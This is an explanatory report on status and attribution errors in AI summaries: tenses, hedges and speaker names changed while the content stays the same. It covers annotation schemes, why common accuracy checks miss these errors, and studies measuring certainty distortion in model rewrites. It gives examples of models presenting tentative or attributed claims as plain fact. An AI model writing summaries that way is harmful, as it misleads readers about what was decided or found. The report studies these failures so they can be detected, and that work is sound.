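# Status and attribution errors in AI summaries

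## What status and attribution errors are

A status error is a statement in a summary that keeps the content of the source (the text being summarized) but changes when it holds or how firmly somebody asserted it. An attribution error keeps the content but attributes it to the wrong person or to nobody. People make both errors when they take minutes or write up notes. Large language models, the AI systems behind most current summarizing software, also make them when they summarize meeting transcripts, medical records, court judgments and news articles.

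Small changes in wording can cause these errors, as in this invented meeting. Ana says, "We used Northwind until March." Ben says, "If the audit goes badly, we might move to Contoso." Chloe says, "I think the cost estimate is too low." A model then summarizes the meeting as, "The team uses Northwind. It will move to Contoso. Ben thinks the cost estimate is too low."

All three sentences are wrong, but a colleague who missed the meeting can't tell, because the suppliers and people named are the right ones. That colleague might ring Northwind for support, start on a Contoso contract and ask Ben to redo the figures.

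### Four parts of a statement

A statement can be split into four parts. The content is what it says, apart from the other three parts. The time is when it holds, whether past, current or planned. The firmness is how strongly somebody asserts it, whether as confirmed, possible, proposed or denied. The holder is the person whose statement it is or, in a medical record, the person a finding is about. Time and firmness together make up the status, and the holder is the attribution. A summary sentence contains a status or attribution error when its content matches the source but its time, firmness or holder does not.

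| Summary sentence | Content | Time | Firmness | Holder | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team uses Northwind. | matches | past became current | matches | Ana became nobody | status |
| It will move to Contoso. | matches | matches | possible, if the audit goes badly, became certain | Ben became nobody | status and attribution |
| Ben thinks the cost estimate is too low. | matches | matches | matches | Chloe became Ben | attribution |

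The summary leaves out both Ana's and Ben's names, but only leaving out Ben's does much harm. Nobody at the meeting would dispute which supplier the team had in February, so "The team used Northwind until March" would be fine without Ana's name. The possible move is Ben's interpretation, and perhaps only his. A missing name matters when someone else at the meeting could have disagreed, so the table lists an attribution error for Contoso but not for Northwind.

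### What "no false words" means

The summary's sentences are false even though, loosely speaking, all their content words come from the source, because changing a tense, an auxiliary verb or a name changes the claim. The model changed "used" to "uses", "might" to "will", and "we" to "the team". In the cost sentence, it only picked the wrong name from the list of speakers.

In a strict sense, "no false words" means that the summary copies sentences verbatim. This makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the summary puts Chloe's "I think the cost estimate is too low" straight after a remark by Ben, without a speaker label, a reader will take "I" to mean Ben.

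An older study gives some idea of how much copying from the source reduces factual errors. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) reports how often people found errors in machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. One system, a pointer-generator network, was an early neural summarizer that copied large stretches of its source, often whole sentences. About 26% of its summaries contained at least one factual error of some kind, compared with 74% for a simpler network of the same generation. Both networks predate today's chat models, so these rates don't describe current systems.

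### Faithfulness, truth and hallucination

Status and attribution errors are failures of faithfulness, which is agreement between a summary and its source, whether or not the source is true. If Ana misremembered and the team really dropped Northwind in April, "The team used Northwind until March" is faithful but false. If the team signed up with Northwind again last week and nobody mentioned it, "The team uses Northwind" happens to be true, but it is still unfaithful because nothing in the transcript supports it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of test sets for hallucination detection, also distinguishes faithfulness from truth in this way.

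"Hallucination" is a much less settled word. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from it. The paper's main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic, and it is also a status error because it turns a current candidacy into a past one. Another model added that the election was in 2016, which is an extrinsic hallucination because the date was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such correct additions where they improve a summary.

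By that definition, all three sentences about the meeting are intrinsic hallucinations. Later definitions make them harder to classify. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) reserve "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source. "The team uses Northwind" qualifies, since Ana said they had stopped. "It will move to Contoso" does not clearly qualify, because Ben said only that it "might". The sentence goes beyond the source without contradicting it, so it is closer to extrinsic, even though it adds no new topic, company or event.

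Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, follow a still newer usage. They call a hallucination intrinsic if the supplied text does not support it, and extrinsic if what the model should have learned in training does not support it. Under this definition, every unfaithful sentence in a summary is an intrinsic hallucination, even if it is entirely invented. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose reserving the word for confident wrong answers, without reference to a source. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. A hallucination rate is therefore of little use to someone worried about status errors unless they know which definition it is based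 on.

### Where existing error lists put these errors

Researchers who check summaries by hand usually work from a list of error types. Two lists come closest to covering status and attribution errors. Pagnoni and colleagues built one for news summaries, known as FRANK, after their dataset. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) provides another for summaries of interviews and city council meetings.

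FRANK bases three of its error types on the parts of an event: predicate errors concern the verb, entity errors concern the main participants, and circumstance errors concern the surrounding details. Circumstance covers time and modality (words like "may" and "must"), but also place, manner and direction. Two more types concern links between statements. A coreference error is a pronoun that points to the wrong person or to nobody, and a discourse-link error is a wrong connection, such as a reversed order of events. The remaining types cover information from outside the article and sentences too ungrammatical to check.

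TofuEval has separate categories for these errors: one for tense and modality errors, one for mis-referencing, which means attaching a property or event to the wrong entity, and one for stating an opinion as fact. As an example of the first, one model wrote that a judge "has allowed" students who did not pass to potentially graduate, when the ruling only *could* allow it. The table below sorts variants of the meeting summary by the published definitions. The placements are inferences, since nobody has annotated this example.

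| Change to the source | FRANK | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|
| "uses" for "used until March" | circumstance | tense/modality |
| "will" for "might" | circumstance | tense/modality |
| the "if" joined to the wrong event | discourse link | reasoning, or nuanced meaning shift |
| "Ben thinks" for "Chloe thinks" | entity | mis-referencing |
| "he thinks", pointing to Ben | coreference | mis-referencing |
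| "The cost estimate is too low", with no name | no obvious home | opinion as fact |

FRANK sorts errors by the piece of grammar that went wrong, so the same attribution error changes category when the summary uses a pronoun instead of a name, even though the harm to the reader is the same. This is a sensible way to study how a model writes, but the categories don't correspond to whether a statement is current, firm and assigned to the right person. TofuEval has a similar problem. In one example, a trial due to resume on Monday is described as "set to begin" that day. TofuEval classifies this under nuanced meaning shift, not tense, although the reader is misled about whether the trial has already started.

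Belikova and Rykov compared FRANK, TofuEval and several other lists and found that the categories correspond many-to-many, so adding up published columns can't give a total for status errors. For example, FRANK's circumstance column includes wrong places, and its entity column includes wrong speakers along with every other kind of wrong participant.

The labels are also less reliable than the tables in these papers suggest. Pagnoni and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their three annotators reached 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, but only 0.39 on the type of error in sentences all three had marked as wrong. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement below 0.5 for the existing datasets with fine-grained human labels. Some of the disagreement is probably due to carelessness,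 but some must come from overlapping categories.

### Event factuality in linguistics

Linguists had a better-fitting description before any of these lists existed. *FactBank* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) presented a collection of texts with labels for how certain each event is. It builds on TimeBank, an older collection that marked events and their times. The labels combine three degrees of certainty (certain, probable, possible) with a positive or negative sign, and further values cover people who do not commit themselves. Each label records a particular person's view of the event. FactBank's term for that person is "source", but this report uses "source" for the text being summarized, so it uses "holder" for the person.

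By default, the holder of a view is the author of the text. Verbs such as "say", "think" and "know" introduce other holders. Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, gives the example of a newspaper sentence in which Slobodan Milosevic's son said the former Yugoslav president had been murdered. The son presents the murder as certain, while the newspaper stays neutral. Since readers know the son's view only through the newspaper, annotators record it as the son's view according to the author.

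The same analysis applies to the Contoso error. An accurate sentence, "Ben said they might move to Contoso", presents the move as possible according to Ben and doesn't commit the summary's writer to a view. "It will move to Contoso" has no reporting verb, so by default it presents the move as certain on the authority of the writer, a language model that had no part in the decision.

The choice of reporting verb also matters. In a later article, *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, Saurí and Pustejovsky (2012) point out that an author who writes "the clients knew" agrees with the clients, while one who writes "the clients said" takes no position. "Chloe knows the cost estimate is too low" would therefore name the right person but present her opinion as fact.

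Their 2012 model describes each judgment by an event, a degree of factuality, a holder and a time. These nearly match the four parts above, except that the time is when the holder took the position, not when the event holds. They include it because people change their minds, as Colin Powell did when he denied in 2001 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and in 2004 defended the position that it had them. They then leave time out of the working model. The Italian research institute FBK labeled the time of the event itself in FactA, a 2016 exercise for language software, but put past and present into a single value, so "used Northwind" and "uses Northwind" would have received the same label.

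In this tradition, "factuality" refers to how a text presents an event, not to whether the text is true. Annotators record that presentation and ignore what they know about the event. Pagnoni and colleagues use the word to mean agreement with the source article, while Alansari and Luqman use it to mean agreement with the real world, so it is worth checking which sense a paper uses.

An annotator also can't always tell from the words alone how firm a statement is. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts extended FactBank in *Veridicality and utterance understanding* and showed that context and world knowledge significantly affect whether readers take an event as real. "We might move to Contoso" means something different from a junior analyst than from the person who signs the contracts. Two careful readers can disagree about how firm Ben was, and a checker should allow for that before calling a small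 shift an error.

Researchers still use the approach. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) pairs each claim in a debate with a holder and a degree of certainty. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025), subtitled "A Hard Problem for LLMs", gives language models FactBank-style instructions. Those instructions label "might" as possibly true and a future event as unknown unless the text indicates a probability. The scheme was designed to label whether things happened, so plans fit it awkwardly. Taken literally, the instructions would mark "It will move to Contoso" as less certain than Ben's "might".

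### Omission and fabrication

Status and attribution errors differ from omissions, which leave a statement out, and from fabrications, which add content that the source lacks, though neither boundary is perfectly sharp. Skipping the cost estimate would have been an omission, and reporting a quote of $40,000 from Contoso would have been a fabrication.

"The team might move to Contoso" keeps Ben's "might" but leaves out the audit. Every summary leaves out details, so a workable test is whether the shortened statement is true whenever the original is. "The team used Northwind" passes because it follows from what Ana said. The Contoso sentence fails because, if the audit goes well and the team rules out the move, Ben's remark is still true but the summary's version is wrong. This is a mild status error.

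One summary sentence in TofuEval could be either an attribution error or a fabrication: "President Obama has called for reforms in the procurement process." Annotators marked it as information from outside the source because the document does not explicitly mention Obama calling for them. The sentence is an attribution error if another speaker in the transcript called for those reforms, and a fabrication if nobody did. To tell which, a checker has to search the transcript for a call for those reforms by any speaker.

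## Why common accuracy checks miss them

Most automated accuracy checks for summaries are one of three types. Word-overlap scores count the words a summary shares with a reference text. Entailment models estimate whether the source supports each summary sentence. Split-and-verify methods break the summary into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each claim separately. A status or attribution error can involve only one auxiliary verb or name, and each method has a step that can lose such a small detail.

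### Word overlap

The best-known overlap score is ROUGE, from 2004. It usually needs a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two summaries share, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both.

Suppose someone at the supplier meeting writes this reference summary: "The team used Northwind until March. It might move to Contoso if the audit goes badly. Chloe thinks the cost estimate is too low." Of the 17 words in the faulty summary, 14 match the reference, all except "uses", "will" and "Ben". The reference has 24 words, so ROUGE-1 precision is 14/17, recall is 14/24, and F1, which combines the two, is 68%.

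An accurate summary might use different words: "Northwind was the supplier up to March. A bad audit could mean a switch to Contoso. Chloe considers the costing an underestimate." Its F1 is 35%, about half the score of the summary that gets everything wrong. ROUGE software can also reduce words to their stems before counting. "Uses" then matches "used", so the time error no longer lowers the faulty summary's score, which rises to 73%.

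Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020), in *Truth or Error?*, criticized developers of neural summarizers for relying almost exclusively on ROUGE, which correlates poorly with human judgment. They give an example of an error that word overlap can hide. A news article described the childcare company Kindercare as a "nationally-acclaimed education, care and resource provider". One summarizer applied the phrase to an employee named Schwab, who was on leave after allegedly dropping her son into a cheetah pit. Nearly every word came from the article, and two of the three annotators missed the mistake.

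### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, software supplies the source as the premise and each summary sentence as the hypothesis.

In principle, this check catches all three errors from the meeting. "We used Northwind until March" rules out "The team uses Northwind", "might" does not entail "will", and Chloe's opinion does not entail anything about Ben's. In practice, whether a checker catches them depends on how its developers set it up.

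A checker that only looks for contradictions passes "It will move to Contoso", while one that requires positive support does not.

The size of the premise also matters. SummaC, a method from 2022, compares each summary sentence with the source sentences one at a time, and its simplest version keeps only the best match. If the software has removed the speaker labels, "I think the cost estimate is too low" looks like strong support for the claim about Ben. The best-match rule also works poorly when a speaker is corrected. If Ben had said "Northwind is our supplier" at the start of the meeting and Ana had then corrected him, the summary sentence "The team uses Northwind" would match Ben's mistaken remark, and Ana's correction would not lower its score.

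Checkers can also miss these errors because of their training data. FactCC, an early checker, was trained on artificial errors, which Lux and colleagues list as swapped names and numbers, swapped pronouns, negated sentences and random noise. The list has no category for turning "might" into "will" or "used" into "uses". Yet Lux and colleagues note that in 2019 Falke and colleagues had already named hypothetical facts reported as real, and quotes given to the wrong person, among summarizers' common mistakes.

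### Splitting a summary into claims

A single verdict on a whole sentence is crude when the sentence says several things. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method, also called FActScore, works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims.
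2. Search software finds relevant passages in a trusted text, such as Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads those passages and labels each claim true or false.

The score for a text y with a list of claims A is the share of its claims that the trusted text supports:

f(y) = (number of supported claims in A) ÷ (number of all claims in A)

A model's FActScore is the average share of claims in its responses that a reference source supports, counting only the prompts it answers. It measures precision, so it doesn't penalize omissions. In 2023, human annotators following the same steps scored short biographies by InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI at 71.5%. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of it.

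Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the trusted text supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the trusted text doesn't conflict with itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions fairly well, but meetings fit them badly. People can argue about whether Ben's "might" supports "The team is considering a move", and speakers often contradict each other. A wrong decision also does more harm than a wrong room number, yet in a summary with 35 claims, roughly the length of ChatGPT's biographies, one reversed decision still leaves a score of 97%.

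Splitting adds another risk, because the checker tests only what the splitter produces. The table shows two made-up ways of splitting the faulty summary.

| Summary sentence | Careless claim | Result | Careful claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team uses Northwind. | The team has used Northwind. | supported | The team uses Northwind now. | not supported |
| It will move to Contoso. | The team discussed moving to Contoso. | supported | The team will definitely move to Contoso. | not supported |
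| Ben thinks the cost estimate is too low. | The cost estimate is too low. | supported by Chloe's remark | Ben thinks the cost estimate is too low. | not supported |

The careless split scores 100% and the careful one 0%, though a sensible splitter would leave sentences this short whole. Longer sentences are riskier. Suppose the audit began in June, and a summary says, "When the audit began in June, the team was using Northwind." A splitter might produce "The audit began in June" and "The team was using Northwind". The transcript supports both claims, since the team did use Northwind at one time, but neither claim includes the summary's error, which was to say that the team was using it when the audit began.

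A careless split into claims can also make an accurate summary look wrong. If "Ben said they might move to Contoso" becomes "They are moving to Contoso", the checker will reject a claim that the summary never made.

Careful checking does catch opinions stated without their holders. In an example from Min and colleagues, PerplexityAI copied a *Guardian* writer's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman from Wikipedia and presented it as fact, and human annotators marked the claim as unsupported. Of 30 errors that Min and colleagues sampled from PerplexityAI's biographies, five were subjective statements, often copied in this way. ChatGPT, used as an automatic checker, was more lenient than the annotators, and most of its mistakes were unsupported claims that it marked as supported.

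Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods in fact-checking, up to August 2026. They found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth, and no accepted formal way to represent the period a claim covers. Some systems rewrite claims so that they can stand alone, such as by replacing "it" with "the team". This clarifies who a claim is about but doesn't supply its dates. Kekatos and colleagues describe the evidence on whether splitting improves accuracy as mixed.

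### Copied sentences that mislead

An extractive summary copies all its sentences or clauses from the source, so none of its wording is made up. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 of these summaries, which 16 systems produced from the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Annotators found at least one problem in 484 of them, or 30.3%.

According to one article, most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, but they do leave their trash. "That's why" an Indian army team plans to climb up and collect waste. One system copied the sentence about failed climbers and the "That's why" sentence but skipped the trash in between, so the army seems to be going because most climbers fail. Another system, which copied clauses instead of whole sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" just before "to clean up the trash", as if they had died for the cleanup.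 In the article, they died trying to reach the peak.

| Problem in the copied summary | Share of 1,600 summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or phrase has an unclear or missing referent | 15.4% |
| A linking word or clause lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |
| A pronoun or phrase points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Two statements have a false connection | 1.1% |

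The two largest groups of errors in the 30% figure are mostly confusing rather than misleading. A summary that starts with "But they do leave their trash" will puzzle readers, who may then go back to the article. Wrong referents and false connections are worse because the summary still reads smoothly, but together they affected at most 5% of summaries.

Existing checks tracked these problems poorly. Zhang and colleagues correlated each check's scores with the number of problem types people had found, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was -0.04 for ROUGE-2, and 0.11 and 0.05 for two entailment checks, FactCC and DAE. The low entailment results make sense because a copied sentence always entails itself. BERTScore, which compares words using learned representations of their meaning, did best of the existing checks, at 0.37.

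Optimizing for ROUGE may even have made the problems worse. Of the 16 systems, the two that chose text to maximize ROUGE against a human summary had the most problems. The system with the fewest took the first three sentences of the article, where the context is usually intact.

Zhang and colleagues built their own automated check, ExtEval, which reached 0.54. It tests whether a pronoun refers to the same thing in the summary as in the article, looks for linking words whose neighboring sentence is missing, and compares the emotional tone of the two texts. Of the wrong referents it flagged, 28 of 32 were real errors, but it found fewer than half of those the annotators had marked. The 16 summarizers are all from 2022 or earlier, but the problem doesn't depend on the model, and any current tool that shows a list of extracted quotes could have it.

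### True statements in a false arrangement

Individually true claims can also form a false account when a model rewrites them. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a man from American football. The model gave the swimmer's birth in 1936 and the other man's death in 1970, as if they were one person. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

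Their revised score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then checks each group against only the Wikipedia page that best fits it. When people applied both scores to 100 biographies per model, Llama fell from 94.8% under FActScore to 78.4% under D-FActScore, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, fell from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama scored higher than another model, Tulu, under FActScore because it was good at copying sentences, but lower under D-FActScore because it was worse at telling people apart.

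Grouping claims by person does not catch false causes. Chiang and Lee point out that Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and that Tokyo has about 14 million people. Joining these facts with "because" produces nonsense, but neither their score nor earlier ones would penalize it.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test set for a subtler version of this problem. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, break each of 1,303 correct summaries of television episodes and books into an ordered list of events. They then shuffled each list and had the model rewrite the events as a smooth story, adding them one at a time as though each happened after the last.

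In their illustration, Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so it seems to provoke the violence. Readers tend to infer a cause when one event follows another, even without the word "because".

Zheng and colleagues set the difficulty of each shuffle by how many pairs of events it reversed. Ten events make 45 pairs. The easiest shuffles reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs, or 36 to 40 of them, while the hardest reverse only 5% to 15%. They gave correct and shuffled summaries to several checks and measured AUC-ROC, the chance that a check scores a random correct summary above a random shuffled one, which would be 50% for random guessing.

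| Check | Average AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% |
| SummaC, two versions | 51.6% and 55.9% |
| ROUGE, three versions | 54.0% to 54.7% |
| AlignScore, a trained sentence-level checker | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% |

FActScore performed at chance. The same language model did almost 14 points better as an LLM judge, comparing the whole summary with the whole source and giving a grade. On this task, splitting the summary into separate claims removed the evidence that the checker needed.

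DoveScore is the researchers' own alternative. It separates claims about events from descriptions that hold regardless of order, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and checks both kinds. It then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = w × E × O + (1 − w) × D

E is the share of event claims that are correct, D is the share of descriptions that are correct, and w is the share of all claims that are about events. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Take a summary in which every claim is correct, half the claims are about events, and half the event pairs are reversed. FActScore gives it 100%. DoveScore gives it 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 75%.

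DoveScore improves greatly on FActScore but beats the plain LLM judge by only one point. On the hardest shuffles it did slightly worse than the judge, at 57.9% against 58.6%. It seems mainly to recover the information lost in splitting. It also covers only one kind of status error, since putting events in the right order won't restore Ben's "might" or Chloe's name.

Zheng and colleagues describe the shuffled stories as made of truthful statements. Each event is true on its own, but the stories present the events in a false chronological order. A splitter that kept "after the breakup" attached to the outing would have given the checker a false claim to reject. The results also date from May 2025 and cover only GPT-4o-mini and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how the strongest models of December 2026 would perform.

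### Retellings that pass a contradiction check

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, October 2026) introduces ReTold-2k, a dataset built from 2,000 news articles. Three small models from different families (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrote the articles as ordinary summaries, at about 55% of the original length, and as short stories from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator or a neutral observer.

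Models tend to rate their own writing leniently, so the two model families that had not produced a text checked it for six types of distortion. For stories, they also decided whether the narrator's viewpoint justified a change, and the rates below exclude the changes they considered justified.

| Distortion | What happens | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim laundering | "Police said" becomes plain fact | 44.9% ± 24.5 | 34.0% ± 13.8 |
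| Selective omission | Important content is missing | 43.7% ± 18.1 | 32.9% ± 16.1 |
| Invented addition | New facts or evaluations appear | 41.7% ± 31.7 | 54.6% ± 26.2 |
| Vanishing actor | "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned" | 1.4% ± 1.3 | 8.3% ± 6.8 |
| Causal fading | "Died from the shelling" becomes shelling and, separately, deaths | 2.4% ± 1.3 | 16.9% ± 13.6 |
| Role reversal | Perpetrator and victim change places | 0% | 1.2% ± 1.3 |

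The ± figures show how far the three judge models differed from one another. Park and colleagues group the last three types as accountability distortions because they change who did what to whom.

A separate audit checked the stories for claims that contradicted the article. After excluding articles on neutral subjects such as trade and sports, it found no contradiction in 562 of 1,445 stories. At least one judge found an accountability distortion in 34.0% of those 562, but both judges found one in only 27 (under 5%). The 34.0% is therefore better read as the share of suspected cases.

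The 34.0% figure is also for stories. Accountability distortions were rare in summaries, so the figure provides very little evidence of how many summaries would pass the same audit with the same fault. The audit misses the distortion because "The village burned" doesn't contradict "The army burned the village". The first sentence follows from the second, so even a strict entailment model would pass it.

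Claim laundering is closer to the concern here, because it is an attribution error in which the summary omits who made the claim, and it was common in summaries. The 44.9% figure is uncertain, though. Pairs of judges disagreed in more than a third of cases involving the three most common distortions, and Park and colleagues claim only that these distortions were common in both kinds of text. The judging instructions also covered any claim that the article attributed to someone, disputed or not, so some of the flagged summaries must have dropped a name harmlessly, as "The team used Northwind until March" drops Ana's.

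The rates also don't show that stories preserve attribution better than summaries. Summaries have no narrator whose viewpoint could excuse a change, so every detection in a summary counted. A simpler count, which used fixed word patterns and no AI judgment, found more attribution phrases in summaries (0.65 per 100 words) than in stories (0.28).

### What a checker is asked to find

Automated checks can still catch these errors if they are instructed to look for them. The ReTold-2k judges found laundered claims because their prompt defined the problem and told them to look for it. The contradiction audit was designed for a different task. Someone checking the supplier summary could likewise ask, for every sentence, whether the timing matches the transcript, whether the speaker was equally firm, and who said it. A competent reader asking those questions would reject all three sentences, and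 a language model might too.

The reply is right about the easiest improvement to make. But it assumes that people can write instructions precise enough for different checkers to apply the same way, and how much the ReTold-2k judges differed suggests they often can't. Three of the researchers also had trouble agreeing when they relabeled 50 cases on which the model judges had split, and all three agreed on only 15. They had deliberately chosen hard cases, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary ones.

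Even with better instructions, a checker can miss what a summary implies beyond its wording. Kekatos and colleagues cite an objection from Chan and colleagues that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than it strictly says. For example, a summary might say, "Chloe thinks the cost estimate is too low. The team used Northwind until March." Each sentence is faithful to the meeting, but together they suggest that the team dropped Northwind over money, which nobody said. A checker that tests only whether the transcript supports each sentence would accept both.

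How much readers infer depends on what they already know. In an example from Lux and colleagues, an article said that Nigel Pearson's football team "continue to fight for Barclays Premier League survival", and the summary said that they "fight for survival". Two annotators accepted the summary, inferring from their knowledge of football that the struggle was already under way and that only relegation was at stake. The third marked it as misleading.

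## How tentative findings become firm ones when text is rewritten

A model can turn a tentative finding into a firm one by deleting a single word. Most research on how often this happens uses scientific papers and radiology reports, where cautious wording is deliberate. The same kind of change can make a proposal appear as a decision in a meeting summary, or remove the doubt from a note that a chatbot stores for later.

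### The words that carry firmness

Writers use hedges such as "may" and "possibly" to mark a claim as uncertain, and verbs such as "suggest" and "appear" to report it without endorsing it. A phrase such as "according to the authors" attributes the claim to the people who made it. The past tense ties a result to the people in the study, and details such as the dose, age group and length of follow-up narrow it further.

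Words that mark a finding as tentative, such as "may", don't name the topic, so a model shortening a sentence can drop them and still produce a grammatical sentence about the right subject. Simplifying is also risky, because the plain verb that replaces an academic phrase is often stronger. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) give examples from real models.

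| What changed | Original | Model's version | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Happiness at having a child "may be strongest" the first time | It "is strongest" the first time | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Cautious verb | Peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions | The decision "is heavily influenced" by colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Source phrase | "These studies provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate | "Scientists have discovered that" they can | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
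| Past tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| Limits | In young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly 0.75 or 1.5 mg dose of dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks | For the same group, dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" | Llama 3.3 70B |

Leaving out the dose and the 26 weeks broadens the dulaglutide claim more than it changes the claim's tense or certainty. The broader claim is still unfaithful, because it could be false even if the trial result is true, for instance if the drug stopped working after a year. A summary can also broaden a claim while making it more tentative. ChatGPT-3.5's sentence about coffee uses a broader tense than the original, but it begins with the more tentative "The results suggest that".

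### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the share of text pairs in which the rewrite expresses a different degree of certainty from the original. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, the shift for one pair is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs where δ is not zero. It splits into upward distortion, where δ is positive and the claim has become firmer, and downward distortion, where δ is negative. All shifts count equally regardless of size, so changing "may" to "probably" counts as much as changing it to "definitely".

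Nobody has a reliable way to measure c(x), the certainty expressed by a single text. Belem and colleagues tried classifiers that score each text separately, but these gave almost any confident sentence close to the top score. One classifier rated "suggested the importance" at 0.997 for certainty and "strongly support the importance" at 0.999. The researchers therefore estimated δ, the difference in certainty, directly by asking an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, to compare the two texts.

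The judge sees the pair as Text A and Text B, without being told which is the original. It picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Because language models can favor a text for its position, the software repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers agree on direction but not on size, the milder one counts. If they disagree on direction, the pair counts as unchanged.

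To see whether people would give similar answers, the researchers recruited 138 annotators and kept 129 after quality checks. Each compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average annotator's answers had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the mean answer of the other annotators, compared with 0.47 for the judge's. The judge therefore follows the group better than a typical annotator does, but this is not hard when annotators agree so little, and with a correlation of 0.47 the judge could easily be wrong about a particular pair.

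In an early trial on artificial pairs, using a simpler prompt that offered three answers, the judge spotted 99 of 100 deliberately weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But it reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, calling nine firmer and four weaker. Some of the distortion in the main results is therefore probably due to the judge mistaking synonyms for changes in certainty.

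### How often models changed the certainty

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified each X-ray sentence. The table shows the share of outputs whose certainty shifted in either direction.

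| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these shifts were slight. When the researchers counted only pairs the judge marked "clearly" different, the share of news rewrites with shifts fell from 44.3%–75.3% to 4.3%–15.6%. An older trained classifier found shifts in 28.7% to 41.8% of the same news rewrites. The measured rate of distortion therefore depends heavily on how small a change counts and on the method used to detect it.

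The direction of the change is better established. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and radiology texts. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often in science texts. In radiology texts, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often. In news rewriting, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it when only clear shifts were counted.

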